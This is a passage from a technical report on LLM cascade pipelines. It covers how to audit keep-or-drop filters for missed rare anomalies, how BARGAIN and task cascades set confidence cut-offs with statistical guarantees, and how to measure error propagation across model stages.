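When anomalies are very rare, checking a random sample of the discarded records is unlikely to show whether the filter is dropping them. If one record in 10,000 is anomalous and the filter drops every anomaly, a sample of 1,000 discarded records will still contain none about 90 percent of the time. Finding no anomalies is therefore only weak evidence that the filter works. *FAME* (2026), a study of rare anomalies in logs, likewise treats a sample with only normal labels as inconclusive.

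To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one lost anomaly, the owner would need to check about 30,000 discarded records if the filter loses every anomaly, and about 300,000 if it loses a tenth of them. An expensive model could read 300,000 records of 1,000 tokens each for $1,200 at the Opus 5.5 price. But if it wrongly flagged 2 percent of them, people would have to sort through 6,000 false alarms to find about three anomalies. Sumers and colleagues point out that, in Anthropic's case, wide human review of unflagged traffic would also raise privacy concerns.

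A targeted audit is more productive. The owner can use fixed rules or an unrelated model to pick out the most suspicious discarded records for people to read. If they find 30 anomalies, the filter has lost at least 30. This is a minimum, not a rate, because the audit finds only what the second method can detect, but a high minimum is enough to show that the filter needs work.

### Planting anomalies

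To estimate the loss rate, the owner can plant known anomalies and count how many the system loses. If the true loss rate is *q* and the losses are independent, the chance that *n* planted anomalies all survive is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a loss rate of *q* or more at 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 percent, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3/*q*.

This is the *rule of three*. For *q* = 1 percent, *n* is 299, so losing none of about 300 planted anomalies supports a loss rate below 1 percent. If the system loses one, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent.

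The 300 anomalies have to be substantially different from one another. If the owner writes 15 examples and makes 20 lightly edited copies of each, the system may handle all the copies of an example alike. The test is then little better than one with 15 cases, which rules out only loss rates above about 18 percent even if the system loses none of them.

The result also applies only to the kinds of anomaly that were planted. Canale's complete pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks (88 percent) of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 14 of 81 (17 percent) of other types. An owner who had planted only the familiar types would have overestimated recall on the others. It helps to have someone who didn't build the filter write the anomalies, but planted anomalies still can't test for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

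For a system like Anthropic's, the owner should add one harmful interaction to each of 300 innocent user histories and run both rounds, because a test account that only misuses the feature would be much too easy to detect. The summaries of the innocent interactions can be reused, so the main cost is the second round. Having Opus 5.5 read all 300 histories would cost $108 at 90,000 tokens each. Red-team accounts could also serve as test cases, because Anthropic knows which accounts they are. Sumers and colleagues mention known red-teamers among the misuse they observed, but they don't report how many red-team attempts the system missed.

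The owner can also trace each planted event that was lost to the round that dropped it. If the first summary lacks the harmful detail, the remedy is a better instruction or a stronger summariser. If the detail is in the first summary but not in the usage report, a stronger first-round model won't help. Instead, the first round can mark rare, serious events, and an ordinary program can send them straight to a reviewer. The second round then only has to look for patterns, since the marked events reach the reviewer without passing through it.

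## Keep-or-drop filters over large document collections

Planted anomalies show how much a finished filter loses. Database researchers try to limit the loss in advance by choosing cut-offs that keep the filter's answers close to those the expensive model would have given. Their methods suit the common task of answering the same yes-or-no question about every document in a collection.

*Model Cascades with BARGAIN*, a manual page for the document-processing tool DocETL, describes one such filter. The user writes a question, such as "Is this document about climate policy?", and names two models. The cheap model answers the question for every document, and the expensive model answers it for a sample and, in some settings, for documents the cheap model is unsure about. The cheap model's confidence is usually the probability it assigns to "yes" as its next token, so measuring it needs no extra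 call.

### Ten contracts and two cut-offs

Suppose a company wants to find the contracts that let the customer cancel early. Here are ten invented ones, ranked by the cheap model's probability of "yes":

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model's probability | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Expensive model's answer | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

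The cascade keeps every contract at or above an upper cut-off, drops every contract below a lower one, and sends the rest to the expensive model. If the expensive model is always right, different cut-offs give these results:

| Upper cut-off | Lower cut-off | Contracts sent to the expensive model | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.10 | 7 | None | None |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 6 | C | None |
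| 0.90 | 0.30 | 4 | C | I |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | C, F | I |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | C, F | G, I |

Lowering the upper cut-off or raising the lower one reduces calls to the expensive model, but the first lets in false positives and the second loses contracts. Moving the cut-offs can't correct errors in the cheap model's ranking. For example, the cheap model wrongly ranks document I below document H, so any cut-off that drops H unchecked also drops I.

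In the last row the two cut-offs coincide, so the expensive model checks nothing and the recall ceiling applies in full.

### Setting the cut-offs from a sample

Choosing cut-offs was easy here because the table gives the expensive model's answer for every contract. In a real collection, getting all those answers would cost as much as not filtering.

hamel.dev's *Cut Classification Costs With a Model Cascade*, a note on a talk by the computer scientist Shreya Shankar, outlines a shortcut. The expensive model labels about 500 documents. The owner then tries every confidence value in this sample as a cut-off and picks the cheapest one that meets the accuracy target. The sample also shows whether the cheap model's confidence is informative enough for a cascade to work at all.

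Done naively, this favours cut-offs that look good by luck, because the owner tries hundreds of them on the same sample. Some earlier methods without a statistical guarantee often had a precision below 65 percent when the user had asked for 90, according to Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*. Their own method, BARGAIN, takes a target *T* and a permitted failure probability δ, and guarantees that

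*P*(quality ≥ *T*) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the random choice of sample. With δ = 0.1, an owner who repeated the whole procedure many times would miss the target in at most a tenth of the attempts. The user chooses what "quality" means:

| Guarantee | What reaches the target *T* | What the expensive model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The share of kept documents that the expensive model would also keep | A sample |
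| Recall | The share of documents the expensive model would keep that the filter keeps | A sample |
| Accuracy | The share of all answers that match the expensive model's | A sample, and every document on which the cheap model's confidence is too low |
| Precision and recall | Both of the first two shares | Enough to set two cut-offs, and every document between them |

The last option comes from DocETL's page. By default, DocETL's filters target recall, so the expensive model doesn't check the doubtful documents. In the page's sample log, GPT-4o labels 137 of 1,000 documents and GPT-4o-mini decides the other 863 alone, for a total of $0.42. At the same price per call, using GPT-4o for all 1,000 would have cost about $2.92.

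### How BARGAIN samples

For precision and accuracy targets, BARGAIN tries up to about 20 candidate cut-offs, starting with the highest. At each one, the expensive model labels random documents from above the cut-off until a statistical test confirms that the target is met. BARGAIN then moves to the next candidate. When it can't confirm one, it stops and returns the last cut-off that passed. It therefore uses few labels on low-confidence documents that the cheap model won't decide anyway.

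The test works like a series of bets. In a simplified version with a 90 percent target, start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.1 each time the expensive model agrees with the cheap one and by 0.1 each time it disagrees. If the true agreement is exactly 90 percent, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,

so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. If it does reach 10, the cut-off passes at δ = 0.1. This takes 25 agreements in a row.

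A more traditional test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, needs 116 labels to reach the same conclusion, even if every label agrees. It also has to divide δ among the 20 candidate cut-offs, which raises the number to 265. BARGAIN doesn't have to divide δ because it stops at the first cut-off that fails. It can return a bad cut-off only if it wrongly passes the highest bad one, and the chance of that is at most δ, however many candidates lie below.

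A single disagreement cuts the simplified test's accumulated evidence by a factor of more than ten. The real test adjusts its bets to how much the labels vary. If the true agreement is 95 percent, a test with well-chosen bets needs roughly 140 labels to confirm the 90 percent target.

### What BARGAIN saves

Zeighami and colleagues tested BARGAIN on eight datasets with *T* = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. Four used GPT-4o-mini as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the expensive one. The table shows the share of GPT-4o calls avoided with the accuracy guarantee, compared with SUPG, an earlier method whose guarantee holds only for very large samples:

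| Documents | SUPG | BARGAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 3.2% | 36.7% |
| Court opinions | 24.4% | 58.6% |
| Film scripts | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 4.4% | 42.9% |

On these collections, BARGAIN avoids 37 percent of the calls on average, compared with 8 percent for SUPG. Each collection had at most 1,000 documents, so the sample took up a large part of the budget. The savings would probably be higher in a bigger archive.

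The paper's headline figure is that BARGAIN reduces cost by "up to 86% more" than the best earlier method. Over all eight datasets, BARGAIN avoids 65 percent of expensive calls on average, and SUPG avoids 35 percent. The 86 percent appears to be the relative difference between these averages. The bill does not fall by 86 percent.

The other four datasets use older image and text classifiers, and three of them inflate the average. BARGAIN avoids about 99 percent of calls to the expensive model on these three, but at most 2 percent of their items are positive. Always answering "no" would therefore meet the 90 percent target without either model.

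### The recall guarantee when positives are rare

An owner who is looking for rare documents needs the recall guarantee, which is harder to provide. BARGAIN tests a cut-off for recall by taking sampled documents that the expensive model labels positive and checking how many lie above the cut-off. If one document in 1,000 is positive, a random sample of 400 will include 0.4 positives on average. Collecting the 25 positives that the simplified test requires would take about 25,000 labels.

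Zeighami and colleagues prove that no method of this general kind can guarantee recall on every dataset and also have good precision when positives are rare. On their dataset with the lowest share of positives, one in 1,000, the strict version of BARGAIN had a precision of 0.1 percent, no better than keeping everything.

They therefore offer a relaxed version that searches for the point on the confidence scale above which positives are reasonably common (at least 2 percent of nearby items in their tests) and guarantees recall only above that point. This raised precision to 97.8 percent on the dataset with the rarest positives, and the method still met the recall target there because nearly all the positives had high scores.

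But the relaxed guarantee doesn't cover an isolated positive that the cheap model scores low, which is the kind of document an anomaly search is meant to find. DocETL's page doesn't mention the relaxation, so an owner with rare positives should check which version the software runs.

### Asking an easier question about less text

An ordinary cascade saves little if the question is too hard for the cheap model, because most documents then go to the expensive model. In *Task Cascades for Efficient Unstructured Data Processing*, Shankar, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) therefore vary the question and the amount of text as well as the model.

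One task is to determine whether a US Supreme Court opinion overturns a lower court's decision. A task cascade might first ask GPT-4o-mini whether a short excerpt mentions a lower court at all. If the answer is a confident "no", the cascade stops, because the opinion can't overturn a lower court's decision. Otherwise it might ask whether the opinion sends the case back to a lower court, then repeat an earlier question on a longer excerpt. Only the opinions still unresolved go to GPT-4o, with the original question and the full text.

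Software builds the cascade from about 200 sample documents:

1. GPT-4o answers the original question for each document and marks the lines it needs to do so.
2. A small classifier learns from these marks to rank passages by relevance, so that each document can start with its most useful part.
3. Another model proposes simpler questions, and the program tests them on a tenth, a quarter, half and all of each document.
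4. The program repeatedly adds the step that saves the most money, provided that the step agrees with GPT-4o often enough on the documents it settles.
5. The proposing model sees which documents still reach GPT-4o and suggests further questions.

The paper gives three savings figures, each against a different baseline. Task cascades cost 86.2 percent less than running GPT-4o on everything, but an ordinary cascade with a guarantee already saves about three quarters, according to the paper's table. Task cascades cost 48.5 percent less than that ordinary cascade. The third figure, 36 percent, is for versions without a guarantee and includes the cost of building the cascade, spread over a million documents. The comparison doesn't include BARGAIN itself.

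Results varied widely between tasks. With the guarantee, the cost of finding emails from Enron executives fell by 91 percent relative to an ordinary cascade, while the cost of classifying biomedical articles rose by 23 percent. Removing parts of the method shows that the changes work only together:

| Version, without a guarantee | Cost relative to an ordinary cascade |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.59 |
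| No simpler questions | 1.21 |
| No shortening of documents | 1.55 |
| Original question on the most relevant quarter of the text | 1.81 |

The last row shows that trimming the cheap model's input may not save money by itself. With too little text to answer the original question, GPT-4o-mini was less often confident, so more documents went to GPT-4o.

The guarantee in these tests is also weaker than BARGAIN's, because Shankar and colleagues set δ to 0.25, which permits a miss in one build out of four. They report that task cascades missed the 90 percent target on one task by less than one percentage point, but their table lists 88.0 percent on court opinions for the version without a guarantee, which is two points short.

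Simpler questions can also cause systematic omissions. If an opinion refers to "the judgment below" and the cheap model doesn't recognise this as a reference to a lower court, the first step will drop the opinion, and probably every other one with the same wording. Checking agreement on 200 documents will reveal this only if the wording is fairly common.

### Agreement with the expensive model is not truth

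All these guarantees treat the expensive model's answers as correct. Suppose 100 contracts in a collection allow early cancellation. The expensive model finds 95 of them and wrongly adds five others, so it labels 100 contracts positive. A cascade with 90 percent recall against those labels keeps 90 of the 100. If the ten it loses are all genuine, it keeps only 85 of the true cases, plus any that the cheap model finds and the expensive one would have missed.

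More generally, let *r* and *p* be the expensive model's true recall and precision, and let *t* be the cascade's recall measured against the expensive model. The cascade's true recall is at least

*r* · (1 − (1 − *t*)/*p*).

With *r* = *p* = 0.95 and a target of *t* = 0.90, this is 0.85. If the expensive model flags too many documents, so that half of its positives are false (*p* = 0.5), the same target gives only 0.76.

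Mistakes that both models make are harder to detect, because they count as agreement. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheap judging model with the stronger judge that would take over its doubtful cases. The stronger judge repeated 81 to 93 percent of the errors among the cheap judge's most confident verdicts, compared with a baseline of 34 to 64 percent. A cascade accepts these verdicts without review. Sending them to the stronger judge would have corrected few of the errors, and a guarantee based on the stronger judge's answers would count most of the errors as correct.

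An owner who needs true recall can have people label the sample instead of the expensive model. BARGAIN's precision and recall modes use the expensive model only to supply labels, so the same mathematics then guarantees agreement with the human labels. Human labels work less well for the accuracy mode, because the expensive model also decides the doubtful documents and can get those wrong. People make labeling errors too, but they are less likely than the expensive model to make the same errors as the cheap one.

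### When low confidence is the wrong reason to ask

Sending a document to the expensive model helps only if that model is more likely to be right about it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best possible rule sends a document *x* on when

*P*(expensive model right | *x*) − *P*(cheap model right | *x*) > *c*,

where *c* is the price of the expensive call, expressed as a gain in accuracy. An ordinary cascade uses only the second probability. This makes no difference if the expensive model is equally reliable on every document, but it can go badly wrong otherwise:

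| Kind of contract | Cheap model right | Expensive model right | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegible scan | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Long contract with many cross-references | 75% | 98% | 23 points |

In this invented example, a cascade that relies on confidence passes on the scans first, although doing so gains almost nothing. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports an extreme case on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Neither model had the necessary knowledge, so passing questions to the larger one didn't help, however well the smaller one's confidence predicted its errors.

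Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the first model's probabilities where the second would do better. The network outperformed using the first model's confidence alone when the second model was a specialist, when some training labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. All these tests used image classifiers, and in one the network overfitted its training examples and failed on new ones.

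*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested the reverse order, in which the strongest model went first and passed its least confident cases to weaker ones. For some kinds of error, passing on 20 to 30 percent of cases raised accuracy, but passing on more eventually lowered it. For one kind, passing on any cases made the results worse. This isn't a cheap-to-expensive pipeline, but the results show that a second opinion doesn't always help.

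### What the cheap model's confidence is worth

Some models' confidence scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) found in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* that GPT-4o-mini, the cheap model in both database studies, assigned a probability of exactly 1 to its answer on 45.7 percent of questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. No cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones within that group. Llama 3.1 405B assigned a probability of exactly 1 on only 0.1 percent of the questions.

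Even the scores below 1 cluster near the top, so the difference between 0.98 and 0.99 can matter a lot. Zellinger and Thomson spread the scores out by replacing each probability *p* with log(1/(1 − *p*)), then used logistic regression to convert these into realistic chances of being right. The new scale reduced the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy by 28 percent. This helps an owner predict the error rate, but it can't correct the ranking, because both steps leave the documents in the same order.

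Ranking quality differs between models. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for marking students' work. A cascade that started with Claude Haiku matched the large model's accuracy at close to the small model's cost. Gemini Lite had more room for improvement, but its confidence hardly varied, so the cascade couldn't identify which cases to send to the large model.

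The most accurate cheap model isn't necessarily the best one to put first. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that cascades did better when they started with Llama 3.1 405B than with Llama 3.3 70B. The 405B model was less accurate by itself but better at checking its own answers.

The difficulty of the documents that reach the expensive model also affects the cascade's accuracy. Suppose the expensive model is right on 90 percent of all documents, and the cheap model decides 80 percent of them and is right on 95 percent of those. The remaining documents are the hard ones, so suppose the expensive model gets only 70 percent of them right. The cascade is then right on 0.76 + 0.14 = 90 percent of all documents, the same as using the expensive model for everything. If the expensive model were still right on 90 percent of the hard documents, the total would be 0.76 + 0.18 = 94 percent.

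Zellinger and Thomson therefore model the confidences jointly along the chain instead of treating them as independent. They link each pair of neighbouring models with a Gumbel copula, a formula that describes how strongly high values of one quantity go with high values of another. It has a single parameter,

θ = 1/(1 − τ),

where τ measures how similarly the two models rank the questions. If the rankings are unrelated, τ = 0 and θ = 1. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, τ was 0.55 in one comparison, which gives θ = 2.2.

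For longer chains, the method assumes that each model's confidence depends only on the confidence of the model just before it. This was approximately true for chains of Llama models but less so for chains that mixed model families. With three or more models, the method improved the trade-off between errors and cost by 4.3 percent on average over a standard search for cut-offs, and by 10.2 percent when there were at most 30 training examples. The method is therefore most useful for long chains with few labeled examples.

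### Confidently wrong on one kind of document

BARGAIN's guarantees depend on the expensive model's labels, so they hold even if the cheap model's confidence is worthless, though poor confidence reduces the savings. However, the guarantee applies to average accuracy over the whole collection. In an archive of 10,000 contracts, a target of 90 percent agreement permits 1,000 wrong answers. If 300 contracts put the right to cancel in an appendix, and the cheap model confidently answers "no" to every one, the cascade can drop them all and still meet its target.

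Zeighami and colleagues tested a severe version of this problem by relabelling 100 low-scoring images as positive. SUPG missed its target in more than 75 percent of runs, although it was permitted to miss in only 10 percent. The strict version of BARGAIN met its target. The relaxed version's guarantee wouldn't cover the low-scoring positives, because a long range of scores with almost no positives separates them from the highest scores.

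*Conformal Cascade* (2026) points out that no single cut-off can separate confident mistakes from easy cases. Its cascade instead calculates a set of plausible answers for each input and accepts the cheap model's answer only if the set contains exactly one. For a yes-or-no question, it sends a document on to the expensive model when both answers are plausible. This limits how often the cascade accepts a wrong answer overall, but a confident mistake can still produce a set containing only the wrong answer.

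If the owner can recognise the difficult kind of document in advance, it's safer to set separate cut-offs for it, using a separate sample of those documents. BARGAIN can set one cut-off for "yes" answers and another for "no" answers. This helps when the cheap model is less reliable on one answer than the other, but not when it is unreliable on a particular kind of document, such as contracts with appendices.

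### When the documents change

BARGAIN's guarantee covers only the collection it sampled, not documents that arrive later. Suppose the cheap model's accepted answers agree with the expensive model's on 95 percent of ordinary contracts and 40 percent of those with appendices. If 2 percent of the contracts have appendices, overall agreement is about 94 percent. If a new supplier raises that share to 20 percent, agreement falls to 84 percent, although neither the model nor the cut-off has changed.

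The cheap model can be as confident on the new documents as on the old ones, so its confidence may give no warning. Jitkrittum and colleagues found a related weakness when they trained image classifiers on many examples of some classes and few of others, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The more uneven the training data, the worse plain confidence performed compared with their learned rules.

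A fresh sample is a better check than the average confidence. The expensive model can label about 140 recent documents above the cut-off, which costs 56 cents with Opus 5.5 if each document is 1,000 tokens. A sample of that size is usually enough to confirm a 90 percent target if the true agreement is still around 95 percent. The owner should also repeat the test after the provider updates either model, because an update can change the confidence scores even if the documents have not changed.

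### What false positives cost

In many pipelines an expensive model reads everything the filter keeps, so each false positive adds an expensive call. Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per input token as Haiku 5.5, so if the filter wrongly keeps 2.5 percent of a collection, having Opus read that portion costs as much as having Haiku read the whole collection.

A high recall target can let in far more than that. Zeighami and colleagues report the precision of BARGAIN's filters with a recall target of 90 percent. From this and the share of positives, one can estimate how much of each collection the filter must keep:

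| Documents | Positive according to GPT-4o | Precision of the filter | Share of the collection kept, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 23% | 40% | 52% |
| Court opinions | 59% | 82% | 65% |
| Film scripts | 22% | 33% | 60% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 25% | 51% | 44% |

At current prices, a filter like the one for film scripts would cost $0.10 per million tokens for the cheap model's reading and $2.40 for the expensive model's, including $1.60 for false positives. That is 37.5 percent cheaper than having Opus read everything, but it would lose up to a tenth of the positives. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer cheap model would probably reject more of the irrelevant scripts.

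The filter still saves money unless it keeps more than 97.5 percent of the collection, so false positives alone rarely make it pointless.

### What irrelevant documents do to the answer

How much false positives harm accuracy depends on how the expensive model reads the documents that the filter keeps. If it judges each one separately, a false positive can't affect its judgement of the others. But if it reads them all together to write one answer, irrelevant documents draw its attention away from the relevant ones and may supply false evidence.

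Narayan and colleagues' experiments offer some evidence that irrelevant text makes a model less accurate. GPT-4o did better with selected passages than with whole filings, and too many repeated extraction jobs lowered accuracy. Neither result isolates the effect of irrelevance, because the input also became longer. A cleaner test would replace irrelevant passages with neutral text of the same length.

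As with the hospital records, the false positives are also likely to be more misleading than randomly chosen documents. In a search for contracts that the customer can cancel early, the filter will wrongly keep contracts that only the supplier can cancel, or that allowed cancellation until an amendment removed the clause.

Each irrelevant document the filter keeps (a false positive) is another chance for the expensive model to make a mistake. If the model mistakes a false positive for evidence 5 percent of the time, independently for each document, the chance of at least one mistake is 23 percent with five false positives and 64 percent with 20. For a question such as "Which customers can cancel early?", one such mistake is enough to put a wrong name on the list.

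An owner can reduce this risk without tightening the filter, which would lose more relevant documents. The expensive model can first judge each kept document separately, then write its answer from those it has confirmed as relevant. It reads the confirmed documents twice. In the film-script example, these are only about a third of what the filter keeps, so the second reading adds about a third to the model's input cost.

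## How to measure error propagation

An owner can use a few hundred test questions with known answers to measure how often an irrelevant document, a missing fact or an overstated finding leads the expensive model to a wrong answer.

### One expensive model, four inputs

The basic experiment asks the same expensive model the same questions four times and changes only what the model reads. Suppose it gives these results on 200 questions:

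| Arm | What the expensive model reads | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The source | 180 | 90% |
| B | The cheap model's summary | 148 | 74% |
| C | A summary of reference quality | 172 | 86% |
| D | The cheap model's summary and the source | 170 | 85% |

Replacing the source with the cheap summary costs 16 points. Arm C splits this loss into two parts:

A − B = (C − B) + (A − C), or 16 = 12 + 4.

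The 12 points were lost because of the quality of the cheap model's summaries, since a better summary of the same length would have kept them. The other 4 were lost because the source was summarised at all. An owner with these results should try a stronger summariser or a better instruction. If arm C had scored only 78 percent, an excellent summariser would recover just 4 points, and it would make more sense to allow longer summaries or let the expensive model open the source.

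In arm D, re-reading the source recovers 11 of the 16 points. The model still scores 5 points lower than in arm A, although it has all the information it had in that arm. Unless this difference is due to chance, the cheap model's summary is lowering the score, as the cheap model's record did in Ganz and colleagues' programming tasks. A production version would open only selected passages to save money, and would probably recover fewer points.

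The split depends on how good the reference summaries are. If better ones raised arm C to 88 percent, the loss from poor summaries would be 14 points instead of 12. Experts can write the reference summaries, or the expensive model can write them with the same instruction and length limit as the cheap one. The expensive model may also work out the answer while summarising and include it, so the owner should check its summaries for conclusions that the source doesn't state.

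If each source is 10,000 tokens long, Opus 5.5 has to read two million tokens for arm A, two million for arm D and two million to write the reference summaries. These six million input tokens cost $24.

### Testing the difference

Both arms answer the same questions, so the owner can compare them one question at a time:

| | Right from the summary | Wrong from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the source | 140 | 40 |
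| Wrong from the source | 8 | 12 |

McNemar's test ignores the 152 questions on which the arms agree and looks only at the other 48. If the summary made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall either way. With *b* = 40 and *c* = 8, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 32² / 48 = 21.3.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. An exact calculation gives a probability of about three in a million that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss is about 10 to 22 points.

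The accuracy lost by summarising is much less certain. If arm A beats arm C on 14 questions and loses on 6, the exact test gives *p* = 0.12, and the interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 8 points. The owner needs about 470 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between arms that disagree on 15 percent of questions.

On 8 questions, the model was right only when it read the summary. The summary may have removed a distraction, or the model may have answered differently by chance. Running arm A twice helps distinguish these explanations. If the second run corrects 7 of the first run's 20 failures, chance probably explains most of the 8.

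The arms must also differ in only one respect. The comparison in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) doesn't meet this condition. The study examines a pipeline in which models generated paragraphs and judged them, with the same limit of five output tokens for both tasks. Five tokens are enough for a verdict of "A" or "B", but they cut the paragraphs short. The limit didn't affect Gemini's paragraphs, because the program called Gemini through separate code. The study then ran a corrected pipeline on the same source texts, so the texts can't explain any difference between the two runs. But the correction also changed the prompt and switched off Gemini's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token limit.

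Good records make such faults easier to find. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), which compared pipelines with and without the source, stored the model, random seed, token limit and a checksum of the test items with every result. It also rejected 12 incomplete result files from interrupted runs.

### Counting origins, repairs and damage

The four arms don't show which stage caused a particular wrong answer. To find out, someone has to mark the output of every stage as right or wrong.

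In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) measured error propagation in chains of three models. A Planner proposed an answer, an Executor saw that answer and solved the question, and a Critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the three roles in eight combinations. All the questions were multiple-choice, so a program could compare each stage's answer with the answer key. Every stage also saw the question, so the setup is closer to a pipeline where later models re-read the source than to one where they rely on a summary.

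The program applied three rules:

- A stage repairs an error if it receives a wrong answer and returns the right one.
- A stage does damage if it receives the right answer and returns a wrong one.
- If the final answer is wrong, the blame goes to the Critic if it received a right answer, otherwise to the Executor if it received one, and otherwise to the Planner.

The counts have to balance:

final errors = Planner's errors − repairs + damage.

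On AGIEval, a set of 263 exam questions, this gives 377 − 179 + 30 = 228 errors over the eight combinations. Barrak publishes rates for repairs and damage but not the totals. The rates appear to cover AGIEval alone, although Barrak describes them as averages over all three test sets. Each rate corresponds to a whole number of AGIEval cases, and the resulting totals exactly match the published accuracies.

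The share of wrong answers from the Planner varied widely:

| Planner | AGIEval (exam questions) | PythonIO (programming) | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% | 3.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 11.0% | 28.6% |

GPT-4o made 213 errors as Planner on AGIEval, but the pipelines it started gave only 84 wrong final answers. At most 39 percent of its errors therefore propagated to the final answer.

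The published repair rates need care, because Barrak divides the repairs by all cases, including those in which the stage received a right answer and had nothing to repair. Dividing by the number of wrong answers received changes the ranking of the Executors:

| Executor | Repairs on AGIEval | Share of all cases | Share of wrong answers received (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 10.0% | 49% |
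| GPT-4o | 12 | 2.3% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1.3% | 14% |

The estimates assume that each Planner made the same number of errors in each of its pipelines. Gemini mostly came after good Planners, so it had few errors to correct, yet Barrak calls it a weak corrector.

Barrak also concludes that most failures begin with the Planner. This follows partly from the rules, which attribute a failure to the Planner whenever all three stages are wrong. If a question is too hard for every model, the Executor might have failed even without the Planner's answer. Running the Executor on the same questions with and without that answer would separate inherited errors from independent ones.

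Stage-by-stage counts can also correct a mistaken explanation for an improvement. On PythonIO, a structured hand-over with saved records raised the accuracy of an all-Claude pipeline from 61.4 to 97.6 percent. Barrak credits the hand-over, but Claude as Planner was already right in 96 percent of cases before it handed anything over. Most of the improvement must come from something earlier, perhaps the new instructions or answer format.

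The same method works for one cheap and one expensive model. Suppose an expert reads the 200 summaries from arm B, without seeing the final answers, and judges 50 of them inadequate. The expensive model still answers correctly from 12 of those 50, but answers wrongly from 14 of the 150 adequate summaries. The total is 50 − 12 + 14 = 52 errors, which matches arm B's 148 correct answers out of 200.

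The expensive model gave wrong answers when it used the other 38 inadequate summaries, so the propagation rate seems to be 38/50, or 76 percent. If it also got 5 of those questions wrong when it used the source, the summaries probably caused only 33 of the errors, and the rate falls to 66 percent.

### How much each stage magnifies an error

Counting treats a cost that is off by 1 percent and one that is off by 50 percent as the same error. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, derive a bound that takes size into account. Let *e*<sub>*k*</sub> be the distance between what stage *k* produces and what it would produce if no stage made any errors. Then

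*e*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ ε<sub>*k*</sub> + *L*<sub>*k*</sub>·*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>.

Here ε<sub>*k*</sub> is the most error the stage adds by itself, and *L*<sub>*k*</sub> is the most by which a perfect version of the stage would multiply a difference in its input. On the same flawed input, the real stage's output differs from the perfect stage's by at most ε<sub>*k*</sub>. The perfect stage's outputs on the flawed and the correct input differ by at most *L*<sub>*k*</sub>·*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, and adding these two limits gives the bound.

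With an incoming error of 0.10 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07 if *L* = 0.5 and 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 if *L* = 1.5. The difference grows along a chain:

| Stages passed | Bound if *L* = 0.5 | Bound if *L* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.433 |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.669 |

For a chain that starts from a correct source, applying the rule repeatedly gives

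*e*<sub>*n*</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ε<sub>*k*</sub> · *L*<sub>*k*+1</sub> · … · *L*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Each stage multiplies the errors it receives by some factor, so an early error is multiplied more times than a late one. If later stages magnify errors, that is a reason to spend money on the first model or on checking its output. If later stages shrink errors, mistakes near the end matter more.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) derives a similar bound for agents that review biomedical literature. The bound limits how far the final outputs of two systems can differ when some of their stages use different components. An owner who wants to replace the cheap model with a newer one also needs to know how much the final output could change. The bound holds for any finite chain, even if some multipliers exceed 1, although it may then be too loose to be useful.

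A stage can magnify an error without making one of its own. In Singh and Pawar's Boeing example, the false cost is off by 12.8 percent. A calculator has ε = 0, but it would compute a growth rate from that cost that is off by about 300 percent.

The simpler method of multiplying accuracies ignores all this. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that automates systematic reviews of medical research, gives the usual figure that ten stages, each 95 percent accurate, are all correct only 60 percent of the time. It adds that this calculation substantially overstates the problem, partly because people correct some errors along the way.

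For text, the hard part is choosing how to measure distance. Deleting "possible" from "possible nodule" changes only one word but may change the treatment, so if the distance counts changed words, *L* is very large and the bound is too loose to be useful. Counting changes to medically important facts would work better, but a person or a model must decide which facts are important.

### Predicting the effect of an error from paired runs

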